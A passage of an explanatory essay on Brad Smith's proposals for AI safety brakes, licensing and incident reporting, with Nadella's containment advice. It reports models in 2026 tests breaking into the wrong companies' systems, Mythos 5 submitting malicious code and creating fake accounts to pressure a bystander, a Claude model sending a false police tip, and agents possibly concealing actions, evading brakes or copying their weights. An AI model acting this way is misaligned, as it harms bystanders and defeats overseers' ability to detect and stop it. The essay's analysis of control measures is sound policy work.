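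The evidence of a real change is better if the comparison starts in 2023. Smith then treated loss of control as a problem to solve before it arrived, and he told Pitchers that it was "good to get it right" with a voluntary code before making one mandatory. By October 2026 he considered voluntary pledges no longer enough. His description of the danger had also changed since May, when he worried that states and criminals would use Mythos to break into computers. In October he said the intruder could be the AI agent itself. The summer's incidents are the obvious explanation, since they made it hard to keep treating such behaviour as a future problem. He has not said whether he still stands by his ten-year forecast about existential threats.

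His new position also exposed him to the charge he had made against Anthropic. If AI is advancing faster than safety, then by the standard he set in June, Microsoft should slow its own AI development, but its superintelligence team is trying to speed up. Smith could answer, much as Anthropic could have, that he wants brakes and inspections rather than a halt, and that one company slowing down alone would not make its rivals any safer.

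### Systems that pursue aims nobody gave them

Because a weapon needs somebody to aim it, Smith's comparison seems to leave out the case that worries many AI researchers most, in which a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Charlotte Siegmann, a co-founder of the AI risk think tank KIRA, listed both abuse and "the unresolved controllability of current and future systems" among the reasons for concern when she commented on the 2023 extinction statement, The Decoder reported.

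This worry is based on how developers make a model. They train it on examples and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its aims, and it may learn something slightly different from what they intended. An agent then chooses its own steps towards a goal, including steps its users never thought to forbid. If the danger arises this way, keeping AI away from criminals will not remove it. The people in charge during the break-ins of 2026 were testers who meant no harm.

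Smith's phrase "break loose" partly answers the objection, because no attacker is directing an agent that breaks loose. His 2024 remark about runaway AI went further, since a system that "would seek to control" humanity has an aim of its own. He therefore recognizes more dangers than his slogan covers. But he has said very little about why a system would behave this way, and his October proposals do not depend on an answer.

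The incidents only partly fit the objection. In the cases Anthropic described, people had given the models a hacking task, and the models carried it out on the wrong targets. That is closer to an accident with a dangerous tool than to a machine pursuing its own goals.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to explain this way. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), so a mistaken belief that the target was imaginary cannot explain the result. People still set the task, but the model attacked a bystander in pursuing it.

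An operator can use an emergency brake without knowing whether a criminal, a configuration error or something in the model's training caused the trouble, so Smith can recommend one without a theory of where an AI system's aims come from. But somebody has to notice the trouble first. In the films Smith cites, people always notice in time, but a real agent might conceal what it was doing, and a company cannot tell victims about a break-in it has not discovered. Discovery can be slow even without concealment. After a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

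## How people are to stay in control: safety brakes and rules like those for aircraft

Smith uses "safety brake" to mean a built-in way for people to slow or stop an AI system that is going wrong. He proposed such brakes in May 2023 in *Governing AI*, Microsoft's policy blueprint, and again that September in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

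Only some systems would need a safety brake, and a program that drafts emails for a power company's staff would not be one of them. Smith suggested that regulators start with highly capable systems that act on large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, work at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm if they failed. He admitted that few systems in 2023 fit this description, but did not want Congress to use that as an excuse for delay.

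The developer would have to build the brake into the system. The company using the system would have to test the brake regularly and prove that its staff could work it. The system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator could intervene if the first brake failed. In the speech that launched the blueprint, which he released as a podcast episode also called *Governing AI*, Smith said that the power company and the data centre must both be able to slow the model down or turn it off.

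Smith's favourite model is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at the New York World's Fair and cut the cable, and his new brake caught the platform. Smith also cites circuit breakers, the emergency brakes on school buses and the collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. Otis's brake and the circuit breaker work automatically, the bus brake needs a driver, and a collision-avoidance system advises pilots, who decide what to do. Anyone writing a law on AI brakes would have to choose between these designs. People are too slow to catch a fault that does its damage in a second, but an automatic brake will sometimes stop a system that is doing nothing wrong.

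### A brake on a power grid

Suppose a regional grid company uses an AI system to decide every few seconds which power stations should produce more and which lines should carry the load. The system meets all four of Smith's conditions. Then a broken sensor gives it false readings, and it starts disconnecting healthy lines.

Under Smith's plan, the system itself should detect unintended consequences and disengage. But a system that relies on a broken sensor will rate its own orders as sensible, so the company needs a separate monitor with its own sensors and a few simple limits, such as disconnecting no more than two lines a minute without a person's approval. If the AI orders a third, the monitor blocks the order and alerts the control room, and the engineer on duty switches the AI off. If the switch fails, the engineer calls the data centre, where staff stop the model.

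Smith's 2023 proposals do not specify what happens after the AI controlling a grid is switched off, which is harder to manage than the shutdown itself. A stopped elevator leaves its passengers stuck but unhurt, whereas a grid still needs a controller because supply has to match demand from one second to the next. The company would need older control software running in parallel, ready to take over, and engineers who still know how to manage without the AI. The regular tests Smith wants could cover this if they included an evening of running the grid without the AI, rather than testing only the switch.

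The brake in the data centre may also be too slow. Suppose its staff need 30 seconds to stop the model after somebody has noticed the trouble and the engineer has called. A system that sends ten commands a second could send another 300 after the call, and stopping it would not reverse any of them. On a grid, those commands could black out a city, so the company in the example needs a monitor that acts without waiting for anyone.

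### Can an AI system get round the brake?

In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft raised an objection to its own proposal by asking whether an AI more capable than people could override the safety brake, or predict what its operators would do and work around them. It answered by citing tests of GPT-4 and Claude by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, which concluded that the models could not yet evade human oversight or make themselves hard to shut down. That was a fair answer about the models of early 2023, but each new model had to be tested again, as Microsoft more or less conceded by calling for continued testing. By the summer of 2026, models were breaking into real companies' computers during tests.

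Nadella offered a better answer in a post on X on 10 October 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He advised assuming that a model is compromised and containing it from the start, Sunil reported. Nadella wrote that the controls on what a model can reach and do "must sit outside the model". He based this on a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. The grid company's monitor follows the same principle, since its limits don't depend on the AI's cooperation. One of Nadella's seven rules was "Trust the model the least", according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026).

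Containment also involves logging what the model does, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice trouble in time. But monitoring catches only what somebody thought to forbid, and an agent with permission to send email can send a false accusation without setting off any alarm. Nadella wanted companies to be able to read a model's written reasoning, but he warned that this reasoning is not always faithful. He also said that using one opaque model to monitor another may create "nested black boxes".

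Microsoft had already drafted a code to keep AI models under human control, according to a September 2026 report in the American Bazaar, Sunil's publication. Nadella's post is a good reason not to rely on that code alone. Microsoft is a model provider, and he wrote that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility". His advice also suits the company commercially, because it sells many of the identity, logging and cloud systems that customers would use to contain a model.

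A safety brake in one data centre cannot stop a copy of the same model running in another. Microsoft admitted in the blueprint that it was "currently trivial" to move a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from country to country. This is a serious problem if criminals steal a model or an agent copies itself to a rented server. It hardly matters for the electricity grid, because a copy abroad has no connection to the power lines and the law can require the company to use a licensed data centre.

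Smith borrows his remedy from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are. Cloud companies would check who was using powerful models on their machines, at least for sensitive purposes, and might report very large training runs to a regulator. This would hinder criminals who rent computers from a law-abiding company. It would do little to stop a gang that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, since running a model takes far less specialised equipment than training one.

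### The three proposals of October 2026

Smith made three proposals in his BBC interview, according to Constantin. One was an emergency brake, much the same as in 2023, with controls both at the companies running the models and in the cloud. It would cover AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Taken literally, this excludes the agents that had caused alarm that summer, because a program that breaks into a company's network controls neither. Smith presumably did not mean to exclude them, but a law with that wording might.

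He also wanted a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. Companies already have similar duties after a data breach. Under European data protection law, for instance, they generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator. In the remarks that Constantin and Reuters reported, Smith didn't give a deadline or name an authority to receive the reports.

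Smith called the third proposal the biggest and most important, but he was least definite about it. According to the subheading of Constantin's article, he wants government sign-off before release, but the article itself describes the measure as "whether" government evaluators should sign off frontier models. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, reported that he wanted independent evaluators to be able to vet new developments, which leaves open whether they could forbid a release. In July he had told Nolan that frontier models need to be assessed before release.

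Smith clearly supports testing by outsiders. He leaned towards giving them a veto when he compared AI with aircraft, which cannot carry passengers without a certificate, but neither report quotes him asking for a veto. If evaluators found that a new model was excellent at writing ransomware, the developer could still release it under a rule that required only an assessment, but not under one that required approval.

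The proposal that sounded boldest in 2026 was a more tentative version of one he had made in 2023. In his launch speech that year, he said of the most powerful models that "AI will require a license", and he compared this with the approval of aircraft, cars and some new foods.

### Aircraft, nuclear power, milk and washing machines

Smith used the milk comparison before the BBC interview. In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), he asked whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't be regulated at least as much as a carton of milk. By October 2026 he had added washing machines to the comparison. He is right that the public takes such rules for granted, which makes the comparisons politically effective. But an inspector can check different things in milk, washing machines and AI.

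| Product | Dangers inspectors know about | Who checks | What frontier AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Metal fatigue, engine failure, icing and many more | A government authority certifies each design | A long public record of failures and their causes |
| Nuclear plant | Overheating, loss of coolant, escape of radiation | A government regulator licenses each plant | Well-understood physical laws that limit what can go wrong |
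| Milk | Bacteria, drug residues | Inspectors visit dairies and laboratories test samples | A cheap test with a clear pass mark |
| Washing machine | Electric shock, fire, flooding | In Europe, usually the manufacturer | Settled standards to build to |

The washing machine is a poor example for Smith's purpose. European manufacturers generally declare that their own machines meet the safety rules, and the authorities step in if a machine proves dangerous. A similar AI law would let a laboratory approve its own product, which is close to what Smith says is no longer enough.

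Independent inspectors check milk for a short list of known hazards. Inspectors of AI models cannot test for an ability that nobody suspects, and Microsoft acknowledged in 2023 that it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users under controlled conditions. Nadella wrote that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Unlike milk, a model can also gain abilities after it is sold, because customers connect it to new tools all the time. Microsoft's blueprint allowed for this by asking for reviews of each critical use as well as of the model.

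Smith does not compare AI with nuclear power in his 2023 speech or testimony. The only such comparison found in a primary text is one clause of the blueprint, outside the foreword he signed, which lists the nuclear industry with aviation and car-making as fields that already practise system safety. Nuclear power does show that a brake may not be enough to make a system safe. Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but they melted down because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling. The grid company in the example would face a similar problem if it could switch off the AI but had nothing to take over its work.

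Aviation is the most helpful comparison, partly because its safety system has failed. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 Max after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, which knew the aircraft better than they did. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI evaluators would probably depend on developers at least as heavily. But aviation became as safe as it is largely because investigators publish the causes of accidents and the whole industry learns from them. Governments could introduce incident reports sooner than Smith's other two proposals, because they don't require prior agreement on what makes a model safe. The reports would also supply the record of failures that certification needs.

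### Why Britain, and why not pledges

Smith wants Britain to lead because, he told the BBC, its AI Security Institute has the best technical ability in the world to test AI models. His other reason was that US officials view Britain differently from the EU, whose AI Act sets rules according to risk, and so might accept British rules where they would resent European ones.

The institute can test models before release only because developers have agreed to show them, which is a weaker check than the certification an aircraft needs. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has told Reuters that the country would consider regulating advanced models if the present system proved insufficient, according to The Jerusalem Post. British law would not by itself bind developers in California or China. A partial answer, from Smith's 2023 testimony, is that countries could recognise one another's safety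 evaluations, just as common standards let an airliner fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. This would also spare Microsoft from seeking separate approval in every market.

The alternative to law in 2026 was a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026). Microsoft did not sign. The accord has four points and relies on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. No court can enforce it, and it sets no penalties for breaking it.

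Constantin reported that Smith thought pledges of this kind were a good step but no longer enough. Smith had already argued to the Senate in 2023 that the risks were too important and too hard to foresee for companies to handle by self-regulation alone. In its blueprint that year, Microsoft warned that some developers would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the dangers. A pledge does not bind a company that refuses to sign, and it may not restrain one that signed but is falling behind its competitors. Microsoft had itself joined an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023, so Smith was not dismissing pledges altogether.

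Londono (2026) judged the accord more favourably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called it in many ways a positive step, though one that left questions unanswered. Companies can agree a pledge faster than Congress can pass a law, and revise it faster when the technology changes. Pledges and laws can also work together, as in Smith's 2023 plan, which used voluntary commitments as a foundation for legislation.

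### Licences and large companies

Critics usually complain that licensing protects companies already in the market. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Microsoft would barely notice, but a start-up with $50 million to spend would lose two-fifths of its budget. Reuters noted a wider suspicion that AI executives who ask for restraint want rules that preserve their lead. Smith has partly conceded the point. According to Windows Central, he warned against "onerous administration that would drive up costs" and acknowledged that Microsoft could cope with it.

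He replies that licences would apply only to a small number of highly capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train anyway. That is fairly convincing for the models but less so for the data centres, because Microsoft's plan would oblige developers of powerful models to use licensed data centres, and Microsoft rents out data centres. The blueprint says companies could build and license their own, but a small developer would still usually end up renting from one of a few giants. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluations, at least for small companies.

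Smith's enthusiasm for licensing has varied with the politics. In May 2023 he endorsed Sam Altman's call for licences and asked for a new agency to issue them. That September he backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licensing under an independent oversight body. But in November 2024 he and Nadella issued a joint statement with the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm hostile to most AI regulation. They argued that AI laws should focus on misuse by bad actors and avoid new barriers to business. When Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025, he spoke mainly about competition with China and told senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

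By July 2026 Smith was again complaining about the lack of rules. "Everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation", he told Nolan, but in his view the United States already had regulation, only without clear or full rules. He said export control was the only tool the American government had when it forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and published no standard for either decision. Smith asked for a law that was not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch".

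Microsoft's interests partly explain this course. In 2024 the likely alternative to a new law was no law, which suited a company selling AI. In 2026 the alternative was an official who could withdraw a product overnight. Smith told Nolan that foreign customers would not buy American services unless they were confident of continued supply, and a clear licensing system would have given them more certainty than an official with that power. The case for safety brakes depends much less on who is in power, and Smith made it in nearly the same words in 2026 as in 2023.
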